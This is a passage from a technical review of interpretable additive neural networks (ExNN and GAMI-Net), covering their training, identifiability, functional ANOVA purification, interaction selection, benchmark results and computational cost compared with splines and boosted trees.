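Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalties on the weights, the scales and the roughness. The difficulty is keeping W orthogonal, because an ordinary gradient step changes each weight separately and would alter the lengths and angles. Yang and colleagues use the Cayley transform, which converts the gradient into a rotation. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and A = GWᵀ − WGᵀ, the update is

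W_new = (I + (τ/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (τ/2)A) W

where τ is the step size, fixed at 0.1. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses the sign of every entry, and for any such matrix the expression in front of W is a pure rotation. It turns all the weight lists together, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. With two features and two curves, training can only turn a pair of perpendicular arrows. At 0° the model is a GAM, and at 45° it has the sum and the difference that a product needs.

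The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the number of curves, usually the number of features or 10, whichever is smaller, and start from a random W that is already orthogonal.
2. For each batch of data, rotate W with the Cayley transform, update all the other parameters with Adam, and normalise the curves.
3. Stop when the error on the validation set no longer improves.
4. Compute each curve's importance ratio, |βj| divided by the sum of all the |β|. Keep the top curves that together reach 95% or 99%, and delete the rest.
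5. Freeze the projections, switch off the two sparsity penalties, and train the remaining parts a little longer.

Pruning is necessary because gradient training shrinks small scales but rarely makes them exactly zero. If four curves have scales of 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their importance ratios are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The 95% rule keeps three curves and the 99% rule keeps all four. The refit lets the remaining curves recover from the shrinkage caused by the penalty on the scales.

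### When is there only one set of curves?

Yang and colleagues prove that ExNN's curves and weights are unique, apart from trivial changes such as reversing the signs of a projection's weights and mirroring its curve. The proof requires that at most one curve is a straight line and that any parabolas all have different coefficients on their squared terms.

The condition on straight lines exists because lines can merge or split. The sum 3x1 + 4x2 can be written as two lines, each over one feature, or as 5·(0.6x1 + 0.8x2), one line over a mix of both. To satisfy the condition, a model has to merge two linear effects that a GAM would have shown separately. Chen, Vaughan and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)*, warn that a linear curve in an xNN can combine several features' effects like this. This does little harm when the curve is exactly straight, because a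 reader can multiply 5 by 0.6 to recover the slope of x1, but there is no such shortcut for a bent curve.

The condition on parabolas has a geometric explanation. The contours of x1² + x2² are circles, so any pair of perpendicular directions describes them equally well, whereas the contours of 2x1² + x2² are ellipses, which have only one pair of axes. In the proof, these axes are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and they are unique when the coefficients differ.

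A product meets the condition because its two parabolas have coefficients of ½ and −½. Without orthogonality, it could be written in infinitely many ways. Vaughan and colleagues give the general formula; for example, x1·x2 equals about 0.52 × [(0.6x1 + 0.8x2)² − (0.6x1 − 0.8x2)²]. The two weighted sums in this version are not orthogonal, so ExNN rules them out and leaves only the equally weighted sum and difference. An earlier theorem by Ming Yuan, for index models in general, guaranteed uniqueness only with at most one parabola, so it did not cover products.

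The theorem assumes the function is known exactly. With noisy data, the directions can be much less certain than the predictions. Peng and colleagues simulated counts from an index model with four features and two curves, then measured the error in the estimated weights. On their scale, directions at right angles to the true ones would score 2. The average error was 0.42 with 400 samples, 0.05 with 2,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. At 2,000 samples, the standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 0.17, more than three times the average, so a minority of fits probably got the directions badly wrong. Their method does not require orthogonal directions, and the true directions were only 45° apart, so ExNN might do better on problems where the true directions are orthogonal.

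A unique representation can also be hard to read. ExNN can represent the product in only one way, but that representation is two parabolas, each over a mix of features rather than a single feature. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* examines whether identifiability provides what users mean by interpretability.

### Six simulations

Yang and colleagues tested ExNN on six artificial regression problems. Each had ten features with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, and noise with a variance of 1, so no model could be expected to get a mean squared error below about 1. They repeated every experiment ten times and tested on 10,000 new samples. The table shows the average errors for the largest sample size. The deep network is an ordinary network with two hidden layers, and the linear model is the lasso, a regression that can drop features.

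| Scenario | ExNN | xNN | Deep network | Random forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: four curves, orthogonal mixes | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 | 1.239 | 2.600 |
| 2: three curves, nearly orthogonal mixes | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.054 | 2.129 |
| 3: exponential of a bounded sum of two products | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 | 1.057 | 1.361 |
| 4: power of a product, times a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 1.089 | 2.118 |
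| 5: linear part plus a ratio of two mixes | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 | 1.052 | 1.240 |
| 6: sine of one mix times exponential of another | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.050 | 1.287 |

In scenario 1, which follows ExNN's assumptions, ExNN recovered all four curves and their weights. The xNN predicted almost as well but split the main sine curve between two similar components. In scenario 2, the xNN's error was marginally lower, but it mixed a linear effect into its nonlinear curves, while ExNN came close to the true components. Good predictions therefore don't show that an index model has found the right curves, and orthogonality does help to find them. However, this evidence comes from plots of one run per scenario, and Yang and colleagues do not measure how closely the curves match the true ones across all ten runs.

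In scenarios 5 and 6, the orthogonality constraint made ExNN less accurate than the xNN at every sample size. In scenario 6, ExNN's error was 1.027 with both 5,000 and 10,000 samples, while the xNN's was 1.003 with both. An error that stops falling as data are added suggests that the model cannot represent the function, which here is a sine of one mix of features multiplied by an exponential of another. Approximating this product closely may take curves along many directions in the plane of those two mixes, but only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues say that the constraint "might be too restrictive" and suggest relaxing it to near-orthogonality.

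Most of the other gaps between ExNN and the xNN are too small to interpret. In scenario 4, the xNN's error rose from 1.024 to 1.035 when the sample doubled to 10,000, so differences of about 0.01 can arise by chance. The gap in scenario 5 is no larger than that, but it is more credible because it is consistent.

The comparison also leaves out GAMs, with or without pairs of features, though they are the most relevant competitor. The simulations therefore do not show how much accuracy the mixes add to single-feature curves, or whether a few heatmaps would have done as well.

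### Loan applications

For a real example, Yang and colleagues used applications to LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, from January 2015 to June 2018. After cleaning, the data contained 1,433,570 accepted and 5,607,986 declined applications. The model predicted the lender's decision from six features: application date, amount, the applicant's risk score, debt-to-income ratio, length of employment and loan purpose.

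An ordinary deep network had the highest AUC and logistic regression the lowest. ExNN and the remaining models fell in between, fairly close together. ExNN learned an approximate GAM on its own, so a reader could read its curves one feature at a time. The risk score had an importance ratio of 45.2% and length of employment had 21.9%. Length of employment mattered mainly for applicants with less than two years of work experience.

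The model generally favoured risk scores around 700, on a scale that runs to 850. A lender has no obvious reason to prefer 700 to 800, so the peak may come from who applied or how LendingClub recorded the scores. A readable curve at least lets an analyst notice the peak and look into its cause.

LendingClub, with six features and millions of rows, is a fairly easy test of readability. Zschech and colleagues tried ExNN on the Adult census data, using socio-demographic and job-related features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each category was a separate input. They judged ExNN's plots hardly interpretable in any meaningful way when many features are involved, and described the model's logic as transparent but difficult to comprehend. ExNN was still the most accurate of the interpretable models on two of their twelve datasets. They used default or recommended settings,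 so a stronger sparsity penalty might have made the plots easier to read.

### What does a mix of features mean?

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, who developed ExNN, soon raised the main objection to it in *GAMI-Net* (2020). They write that the practical meaning of a weighted combination of raw features is usually hard to explain, whereas each raw feature has a meaning of its own. They conclude that a GAM is simpler and more interpretable than an index model for real applications, although it handles mathematically complex functions less well.

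Vaughan and colleagues had tried to restore a feature-by-feature view with "conditional effect" plots, which show how the prediction changes with one feature while all the others stay at zero, which is usually their average. In one simulation, the outcome included the terms 0.5·x1 and 0.5·x3·x4, with all features between −1 and 1. The xNN fitted the data almost perfectly, using two parabolas to represent the product. But the plots for x3 and x4 were both flat, because x3·x4 is zero whenever either feature is zero. A reader would conclude that x3 and x4 have no effect, although together they can move the prediction as far as x1 can.

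In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) defend ExNN by arguing that sparse projections, which involve few features, are easier to interpret, and that near-orthogonal projections reduce confounding between effects. They still give ExNN three stars out of four for interpretability, against three and a half for GAMs and GAMI-Net. The stars reflect the judgement of ExNN's designers, not a test with users, but the designers had little reason to underrate their own model.

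The defence seems right about cases like LendingClub, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. When sparsity reduces every projection to a single feature, ExNN is readable because it has become a GAM, and fitting a GAM directly would have been simpler. When the projections capture something a GAM cannot, such as a product of features, the curves can't be read feature by feature. Some mixes of features do have a plain meaning, such as the sum of two debts or the difference between two blood-pressure readings. But an analyst can't count on training to find them, because the penalties favour projections with few nonzero weights, whether or not the features belong together.

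Chen and colleagues propose AxNN, a design that relates the curves to the original features. It first fits single-feature curves, then adds xNNs to capture what those curves miss. Afterwards it groups the xNN curves by which features have weights above a threshold, which they recommend setting between 0.15 and 0.3. Curves with weights of (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) and (0.9, −0.9, 0.05) both count as interactions of x1 and x2, so AxNN adds them and draws the sum as one heatmap. The two parabolas that make up a product therefore appear as a single heatmap of that product. The interaction labels are approximate because the small weights stay in the model. In one simulation, AxNN also merged two overlapping three-feature interactions into a single four-feature one, which a heatmap cannot show.

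Phan and colleagues, who use the same form of model as the xNN, accept that projection "precludes the direct visualization of input contributions". They instead rank the inputs over the whole dataset, and replace the learned curves with short formulas where they can. They consider mixing features worthwhile when interactions involve many features at once, are concentrated in a few directions, or are unknown in advance. They consider models with explicit pairwise terms more directly interpretable when a few pairs of raw features account for most of the pattern.

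## How does GAMI-Net add pairs of features without blurring the single-feature curves?

GAMI-Net goes back to using raw features, giving each its own network as a NAM does. It adds networks that each take two features and produce a heatmap of their interaction. A heatmap over age and blood pressure can also represent anything that the separate age and blood-pressure curves can. Part of the effect of age can therefore end up in the heatmap, which makes the age curve misleading even if every prediction is right.

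### One function, several drawings

Suppose the outcome is x1·x2, and the two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One way to draw this model is as a single heatmap of the product, with two flat curves. But

x1·x2 = ¼ + ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x2 − ½) + (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)

so the same model is also a constant, two rising lines and a smaller interaction. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, the four parts are 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.48, the product. No test of accuracy can choose between the two drawings because they make identical predictions. Yet the curves in one suggest that neither feature matters by itself, and the curves in the other suggest that both do.

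Two ways of writing the same function can even show a feature's effect going in opposite directions. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give the example x1 + x2 + x1·x2, which also equals −x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2). The curve for x1 rises in the first version and falls in the second. The function also equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has no single-feature curves at all. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this kind of extreme case to make the same point in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Centring every part does not help, because it shifts the curves up or down without changing their slopes.

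The usual rule for choosing one version is functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). Under this rule an interaction may contain only the variation that functions of fewer features cannot explain. For two independent features, the calculation is:

1. The constant is the average of the function over the data.
2. The curve for x1 is the average of the function over x2, at each value of x1, minus the constant.
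3. The curve for x2 is the same with the roles swapped.
4. The heatmap is whatever remains.

Averaging x1·x2 over x2 gives ½x1, and subtracting the constant ¼ gives the line ½(x1 − ½) from the formula above. Every row and column of the remaining heatmap averages zero, so no more of it can be moved into a single-feature curve. In Park and colleagues' example, the rule gives both features a slope of 1.5, whichever version one starts from. Correlated features need a weighted form of the rule, in which the heatmap multiplied by any function of just one of the two features must average zero over the data.

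The split between single-feature curves and interactions depends on the data as well as on the function. For the product x1 × x2, the slope of the curve for x1 is the average of x2, so if both features average zero, both curves are flat and the whole function is interaction. A hospital with older patients could get different curves from the same formula. Lengerich and colleagues tried several weightings of the data on models of criminal reoffending, and the strength of the main effects varied considerably.

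Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the outcome. For example, x1 and x2 interact in the product x1·x2 but not in its logarithm, log x1 + log x2. For a yes-or-no outcome, GAMI-Net's heatmaps show interactions in the log-odds, so two features without a heatmap may still interact in their effect on the risk.

### The formula and its three constraints

GAMI-Net's formula is that of a GA2M, with h for the main effects and f for the pairwise interactions:

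g(E[y]) = μ + Σ hj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

The sums include only the features and pairs selected during training. Every h and f is a separate network, by default with five hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and its output must average zero over the data. A categorical feature such as the season gets one number per category instead of a curve. Yang and colleagues add three constraints, which they call sparsity, heredity and marginal clarity.

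Sparsity means dropping the terms that contribute little. A term's contribution is measured by its variance over the data, so a nearly flat curve ranks low.

Heredity restricts which pairs GAMI-Net can test. GAMI-Net uses the weak version, in which a pair is eligible if at least one of its two features has a selected main effect; the strong version would require both. Yang and colleagues choose the weak rule partly because it saves computation by shortening the list of pairs to test. They also cite a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments, in which interactions tended to follow this pattern.

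Marginal clarity is the constraint that is meant to keep the curves from blurring. It is a penalty on the overlap between an interaction and each of its main effects:

Ω(hj, fjk) = | average over cases of hj(xj) · fjk(xj, xk) |

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of these overlaps, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the curve for x1 is ½(x1 − ½) and the heatmap is the whole centred product, x1·x2 − ¼. The heatmap then tends to be high where the curve is high, and the overlap is 1/48 (about 0.021). If the heatmap is instead (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½), the overlap is zero.

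However, zero overlap does not guarantee a pure interaction. Ω compares the heatmap only with the curve the model has learned for x1, whereas functional ANOVA compares it with every function of x1. If the learned curve is a straight line and the heatmap contains a symmetrical U shape over x1, the products cancel and Ω is zero, even though the U is a main effect that belongs in the curve. The sum also omits features whose main effects the model has dropped. Under weak heredity, such a feature can still appear in a heatmap, where no penalty keeps out its main effect. The dropped effect was presumably small, so this gap probably matters less than the first.

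### A penalty during training, or purification afterwards

Lengerich and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They let the model train however it likes and then move the misplaced effects, a step they call purification. Suppose a heatmap adds 1 to the log-odds when a patient has both condition A and condition B, and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common:

1. The row of patients without A averages 0 and the row with A averages ½. Subtract these averages from the rows and add them to the main effect of A.
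2. The columns for B now average −¼ and +¼. Subtract these too, and add them to the main effect of B.
3. The main effect of A averages ¼, so move that amount to the constant.

The heatmap is left with a checkerboard of +¼ and −¼. A and B each have a main effect of −¼ when absent and +¼ when present, and the constant is ¼. A patient with both conditions still gets ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, so the predictions have not changed. A heatmap that adds 1 for patients with either condition produces the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

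When some combinations are more common than others, correcting the columns disturbs the rows, so the algorithm has to repeat the passes. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges quickly, and in their experiments the first pass moved almost all of the misplaced effect.

Their results on real data show how misleading a heatmap can be before purification. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the heatmap of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the separate influences of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. That model had no built-in preference for main effects, so a GA2M for deaths in intensive care is a stronger test. It was trained in two stages so that the curves would absorb as much as possible before the heatmaps were fitted. Purification barely changed its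 age curve but significantly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions. Fitting the curves first is therefore not enough to keep them separate from the heatmaps, which is a good argument for GAMI-Net's penalty.

Unlike a penalty, purification satisfies the functional ANOVA conditions almost exactly and leaves the predictions unchanged. Yang and colleagues used a penalty because Lengerich's purification algorithm works on step functions, such as sums of trees, and a network's output is continuous.

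That reason is now much weaker. Hu and colleagues purify their own tree-based model by fitting two spline curves to each heatmap's values on the training data, then subtracting the curves from the heatmap and adding them to the main effects. The procedure uses only the heatmap's outputs, so it should work equally well on a network. Park and colleagues purify a neural model after training by averaging over 100 quantiles of each feature, which takes a few seconds with up to 100 features. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) instead builds the zero-average condition into the model from the start.

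A penalty has an advantage over purification because it acts while the model is still learning. Lengerich and colleagues found that purified curves can be rougher than the originals, since noise that was hidden in the heatmaps moves into the curves. An analyst can use both, and purifying a GAMI-Net after training looks like a precaution that takes little extra work.

### Three stages of training

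GAMI-Net is trained in stages, so that the curves get the first chance to explain the data:

1. Train all the main-effect networks together, with the interactions fixed at zero. Centre the curves and drop the trivial ones.
2. Freeze the curves and compute the residuals. Rank the eligible pairs by how well a very simple model of each pair explains the residuals, and keep at most 20. Train networks for these pairs together, with the clarity penalty switched on, then centre them and drop the trivial ones.
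3. Unfreeze everything that is left and retrain it jointly, still with the penalty, and centre it again.

The last stage is necessary because the earlier ones leave two kinds of error. First, dropping a term can bias the terms that remain. Second, the heatmaps were fitted with the curves held fixed, and those curves were fitted as if no interactions existed.

To prune the main effects, GAMI-Net starts with only the constant and adds the effects back one at a time, in order of decreasing variance, recording the loss on validation data each time. It then keeps the smallest number of terms whose loss is within 1% of the best. If the losses for zero to five terms are 1.000, 0.700, 0.550, 0.503, 0.500 and 0.502, the cutoff is 0.505, so the model keeps three terms. GAMI-Net then prunes the pairs by the same rule. The 1% tolerance can result in a smaller but slightly less accurate model, and an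 analyst can tighten it.

GAMI-Net ranks pairs with FAST, the four-quadrant test that Lou and colleagues developed for tree-based GA2Ms. FAST tries every combination of one cut on each feature. Running totals make each combination quick to evaluate, because the sums for three quadrants follow from the fourth. Heredity reduces the work further by limiting the search to pairs in which at least one feature has a surviving main effect. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, but if only six main effects survive, 579 pairs remain.

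After training, GAMI-Net gives each term an importance ratio, which is the term's variance divided by the sum of all the terms' variances. In the purified version of x1·x2, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, each main effect has a ratio of 3/7, or 43%, and the interaction has 14%. If the heatmap kept the whole product, its ratio would be 100%. The ratios are therefore meaningful only to the extent that the main effects and interactions have been separated, so *META-ANOVA* (2024) measures importance only after transforming the components to satisfy the functional ANOVA conditions. The ratios also can't be compared with ExNN's, which use a curve's scale instead of its variance. Doubling a curve's height quadruples its variance, so GAMI-Net's ratios make large effects look more dominant than ExNN's do.

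### Can it find the right terms?

Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net on artificial data with 100 features, of which only six affected the outcome. The formula contained a parabola in x1, a decaying exponential in x2, the term 3·sin(2π·x3·x4), a more complicated joint function of x5 and x6, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is written with two main effects and two interactions, but under functional ANOVA it has six main effects, because both interactions have parts that depend on one feature alone.

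With 10,000 samples and uniform features, GAMI-Net kept exactly those six main effects and two interactions, and their shapes were close to the true ones. Its average test RMSE was 1.044, compared with about 1 from the noise alone. The EBM used for comparison does no pruning, so it kept all 100 main effects and the 20 interactions it was set to fit. The true effects made up only about 80% of the EBM's total importance, and the rest went to terms that are not in the true model. Its RMSE was 1.155 on the training data and 1.799 on the test data, which suggests that it fitted a lot of noise.

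The test shows that the selection procedure can work, but the conditions suited GAMI-Net. The true function was smooth, whereas EBMs build their curves from steps, and almost all the features were irrelevant, which favours models that prune. Sample size also mattered. With 1,000 samples, GAMI-Net still had the lowest error of the models tested, but its RMSE was 1.712 and varied by 0.403 between repetitions, so it probably missed some components in some runs.

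Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the clarity penalty on this synthetic function and on two real datasets. One records whether each of 45,211 bank clients subscribed to a deposit, and the other records hourly bike rentals. The table gives the test accuracy, followed by the total overlap between main effects and interactions.

| Model | Synthetic: RMSE, overlap | Bank: AUC, overlap | Bikes: RMSE, overlap |
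|---|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net, λ = 1 | 1.044, 0.0003 | 0.919, 0.0015 | 55.8, 0.0005 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.1 | 1.058, 0.0002 | 0.933, 0.028 | 53.7, 0.0007 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.01 | 1.056, 0.0006 | 0.934, 0.074 | 53.4, 0.0014 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.001 | 1.058, 0.0024 | 0.934, 0.373 | 53.7, 0.0050 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.0001 | 1.072, 0.0037 | 0.933, 1.509 | 53.6, 0.0137 |
| EBM | 1.799, 0.0007 | 0.932, 1.023 | 57.5, 0.0026 |

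The effect is clearest in the bank results, where raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the overlap about fiftyfold without changing the AUC. Models with well-separated terms and models with badly mixed terms evidently fit the data almost equally well, so without a penalty the mixture is more or less arbitrary. Raising λ further, to 1, reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues chose 0.1 for real data and 1 for the simulation.

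With the weakest penalty, GAMI-Net's terms overlapped more than the EBM's on all three datasets. The separation therefore comes from the penalty, not from using networks or training in stages. Overlap can't be compared between datasets because it grows with the size of the curves and the number of pairs.

Removing the heredity rule raised the RMSE on the synthetic data only from 1.044 to 1.045 and did not change the bank or bike scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that heredity shortens the search without hurting accuracy. But none of these datasets is a demanding test of the rule. Both synthetic interactions involve features with visible main effects, so the rule allows them. The bike model that Yang and colleagues plot selected 9 of 12 main effects, so the rule excluded only 3 of the 66 pairs, those among the three unselected features. In the bank model it excluded 10 of 120.

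### The bike-rental model

The bike data cover 17,379 hours of rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, with 12 features such as the hour, the weather and whether it was a working day. The hour is the most important main effect, with an importance ratio of 39.2%, and its curve peaks at about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The year comes next, because rentals grew, followed by the "feels like" temperature, which lowers rentals when it is below about 20°C. The most notable interaction is between the hour and whether it was a working day.

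These terms all make sense, and the pairs are worth having, since a spline GAM without them had nearly twice the error. But the model has 9 main effects and 20 heatmaps, which is a lot to read. All 20 candidate pairs, the most allowed, survived pruning, so a higher limit might have produced more heatmaps.

Even when the effects are cleanly separated, a reader needs to look at the heatmaps as well as the curves. The curve for the hour is an average over working days and days off. In the guide to their PiML toolbox, Yang and colleagues fit another GAMI-Net to the same data and show its heatmap of hour and day of the week. At 2 p.m., the heatmap adds 0.07 to the prediction at weekends and subtracts 0.06 from Monday to Friday, on a rescaled outcome. In one case that the guide explains in detail, the curve for the hour contributes little, but the hour becomes the second most important feature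 once the heatmaps that involve it are included.

The toolbox also reports a total for each feature, which combines its curve with all its heatmaps. These totals are a useful summary of a single prediction, though each interaction counts towards two features. The later PyTorch version of GAMI-Net can penalise curves that slope the wrong way, for example if a bank requires predicted risk to fall as credit scores rise.

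### Interactions that never reach a heatmap

Because of heredity, GAMI-Net misses an interaction between two features when neither has a main effect. It drops both features' curves in the first stage and never tests the pair. Two examples are the product of two independent features that both average zero and the checkerboard from the purification example without its main effects.

Exact cancellation is rare in real data, but the 1% tolerance means GAMI-Net can also miss an interaction when the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose the outcome is x1·x2, and both features have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.05. The main effects are then lines with a slope of 0.05, and together they explain only about 0.5% of the variation. Including them lowers the mean squared error from 1.005 to 1.000. That difference is within the tolerance, so GAMI-Net would drop both main effects and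 therefore the interaction, which accounts for 99.5% of the variation. In a larger model, strong effects of other features would not help this pair, because heredity requires a selected main effect for at least one of the pair's own features.

How much this matters depends on how often strong interactions lack main effects. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) bases its search on the assumption that they seldom do, and calls the trace an interaction leaves on the main effects its "Effect Footprint". In *Reluctant Interaction Modeling*, Yu, Bien and Tibshirani (2019) propose the looser principle of preferring a main effect to an interaction when all else is equal. This keeps most of the readability benefit without ruling out any pair in advance. With a few dozen features, testing every pair is feasible, and switching heredity off seems safer.

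FAST's crude ranking can still exclude pairs that pass the heredity rule. Hu and colleagues, who include two of GAMI-Net's designers, used simulated data with known interactions to compare GAMI-Net with their own GAMI-Lin-T, a GA2M made of small trees with linear models in their leaves. One of the simulated functions included two interactions made of sine waves, which rise and fall several times over the range of the data, so the highs and lows largely cancel within each quadrant. GAMI-Net missed both interactions when the features had a correlation of 0.5.

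More data does not remove the error from a missed pair. In that simulation, GAMI-Net's mean squared error was 0.460 with 50,000 rows and 0.445 with 500,000, while GAMI-Lin-T's was 0.286 and 0.271. The networks did not cause this error, since they can learn a wave well when the ranking selects the pair. With uncorrelated features and 500,000 rows, GAMI-Net had the lowest error of all the models, at 0.256.

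Correlated features can also make GAMI-Net miss true interactions. Lou and colleagues had warned that if x2 and x3 interact and x1 closely follows x3, then x1 and x2 may look like an interacting pair. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, with eight true interactions and correlated features, false pairs that mimicked the strong interactions pushed two weaker true ones out of GAMI-Net's top ten. GAMI-Lin-T found all eight because it ranks the pairs again after fitting the first batch, when the false pairs no longer account for any of the remaining error. GAMI-Net ranks the pairs only once, and although its joint retraining can correct the shapes of the selected terms, it cannot add a pair that the ranking left out.

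GAMI-Lin-T also ranks pairs with a more flexible test, described in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022). It fits a small tree that splits on one feature and models the other with a spline, then swaps their roles and keeps the better fit. GAMI-Net's networks do not depend on FAST, so a future version could adopt this test, or repeat the ranking, without changing the rest of the design.

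The softness of the clarity penalty seems to have had milder effects. On a million mortgage records, Hu and colleagues found that GAMI-Lin-T, which purifies its terms, had stronger main effects than GAMI-Net for credit score, unemployment rate and a few other features. They attribute the difference to purification, and report that these differences were small in simulations with numerical outcomes but can be larger for yes-or-no outcomes. The two models also selected different interactions on the mortgage data, so purification may not be the only cause.

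Even perfect separation of main effects from interactions would not recover the formula that generated the data. Hu and colleagues point out that when x1 and x2 are highly correlated, x1·x2 behaves much like the square of either one. In their simulation with correlated features and several product terms, x1 to x5 had linear main effects in the true formula, but GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T both fitted main effects that were partly quadratic. Functional ANOVA assigns to the main effects everything that single-feature curves can fit, including the part of an interaction that looks like a main effect because of correlation. An analyst who sees a bend in such a curve can't tell from the graph whether the feature has a curved effect of its own or interacts with a correlated feature.

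## How much do these models cost to train compared with splines and boosted trees?

Training a neural GAM usually takes far more computation than fitting splines or boosted trees, although some newer designs remove most of the difference. Published timings are incomplete, and no comparison seems to have run splines, EBMs, NAM, ExNN and GAMI-Net on the same machine. This section therefore bases some of the comparison on each model's size and the settings its designers used.

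### Counting parameters

Training a network means setting its parameters, which are the weights on its connections and one constant for each unit. In a NAM with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, each feature network has:

- 64 weights and 64 constants in the first layer (128 parameters)
- 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants in the second (4,160)
- 64 × 32 weights and 32 constants in the third (2,080)
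- 32 weights and one constant in the output (33)

That makes 6,401 parameters for one curve. The alternative design with 1,024 ExU units has about half as many, 3,073.

A spline needs far fewer. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo give a default of ten building blocks per curve for the splines in the R package deepregression, so each curve has about ten weights to estimate. GAMI-Net's networks are about as large as a NAM's, while ExNN's are tiny, with only 10 and 6 hidden units. For a dataset with 20 features, the totals are:

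| Model | Parameters per curve or heatmap | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Spline GAM | about 10 | about 200 |
| ExNN with 10 curves | 93, plus 20 projection weights and a scale | about 1,100 |
| One NAM | 6,401 | about 128,000 |
| GAMI-Net with 20 curves and 20 heatmaps | 6,681 per curve, 6,721 per heatmap | about 268,000 |
| Ensemble of 20 NAMs | 6,401 in each NAM | about 2.6 million |

GAMI-Net's limit of 20 pairs keeps its pairwise networks to about 134,000 parameters in total. With 100 features, networks for all 4,950 pairs would have about 33 million. The quick test that ranks the pairs therefore saves computation and keeps the model readable.

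### From parameters to computation

Training a network takes roughly three multiplications per weight each time it processes a row, one to compute the prediction and two to work out how to adjust the weights. With 10,000 rows and 20 features, a NAM needs about 3.8 billion multiplications for one pass through the data.

Fitting a spline GAM with 200 weights mostly means multiplying every pair of building blocks together for every row. With 10,000 rows, that takes about 10,000 × 200 × 200 = 400 million multiplications. One pass of NAM training takes about ten times as much computation as solving for the whole spline model once. The spline software may have to solve the model dozens of times to choose how smooth the curves should be, but a NAM may need hundreds of passes.

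The spline model's advantage shrinks as features are added, because doubling the number of features doubles the work in a NAM but quadruples it in a spline model that estimates all its weights together. By the same rough arithmetic, a single spline solution with 1,000 features takes as much computation as five NAM passes. Backfitting avoids this growth because it fits one curve at a time.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast a NAM's few networks with the millions of trees in a tree-based GAM. That contrast is easier to judge from the arithmetic each network or tree requires. If the software has already sorted a feature's values into bins, fitting a small tree takes little more than one addition per row, plus a comparison of the possible cuts. A feature network needs about 19,000 multiplications per row on every pass, so one pass through one network takes about as much arithmetic as fitting several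 thousand small trees.

### Passes, repeats and tuning

Agarwal and colleagues trained each NAM for up to 1,000 passes over the training data. They tested on five different portions of each dataset, and for each portion they trained 20 NAMs on different random splits of the remaining rows. This took 100 training runs per dataset, although someone who only wants a working model could train a single ensemble of 20. For the EBMs, they used 100 splits per portion instead of 20.

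Tuning adds to the compute needed for training. A NAM has five settings to choose: the learning rate, the output penalty, weight decay, dropout and feature dropout. Agarwal and colleagues chose them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings to try. Their search allowed 11 values for dropout and 4 for feature dropout, or 44 combinations, and the other three settings varied continuously. They ran all their neural networks on Tesla P100 GPUs. A search of 50 trials would take more compute than training the final ensemble.

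GAMI-Net allows more training passes but trains a single network rather than an ensemble. Yang and colleagues set limits of 5,000 passes for the main effects, 5,000 for the interactions and 500 for the final joint training, and stop early once the validation error has not improved for 50 passes. These limits seem higher than necessary, since Hu and colleagues fixed the number of passes at 200 after consulting GAMI-Net's designers about settings for datasets of up to a million rows.

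A neural GAM does not have to be hard to tune. Hu and colleagues fixed all of GAMI-Net's main settings in advance, but tried 12 random combinations of three settings for the EBM. ExNN probably takes more work to tune because the analyst has to balance its three penalties, while spline software usually sets its penalties automatically.

Other researchers train NAMs for far fewer passes over the data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses only 10, compared with a maximum of 1,000 under Agarwal and colleagues' settings. The difference in weight updates is smaller, because the 2026 paper updates the weights after every 32 rows instead of every 1,024. On 10,000 rows, that makes about 3,100 updates, against a maximum of about 10,000. Even so, when a benchmark reports a short training time for a NAM, the model may be undertrained.

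### Measured times

*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) gives the most direct timings, measured on a lending dataset with five features and 10,000 training rows. The table includes two neural designs that need less compute to train, explained below, and NODE-GAM, which builds its curves from differentiable decision trees.

| Model | Processor | Time per pass |
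|---|---|---|
| NAM | GPU | 5.5 seconds |
| Neural basis model | GPU | 3.5 seconds |
| NODE-GAM | not stated | 0.25 seconds |
| EBM | CPU | 0.05 seconds |
| Gaussian process NAM | CPU | 0.05 seconds |

The NAM took 110 times as long per pass as the EBM, even with a GPU. A run of all 1,000 passes would take about an hour and a half, and training 20 NAMs one after another for an ensemble would take about 31 hours.

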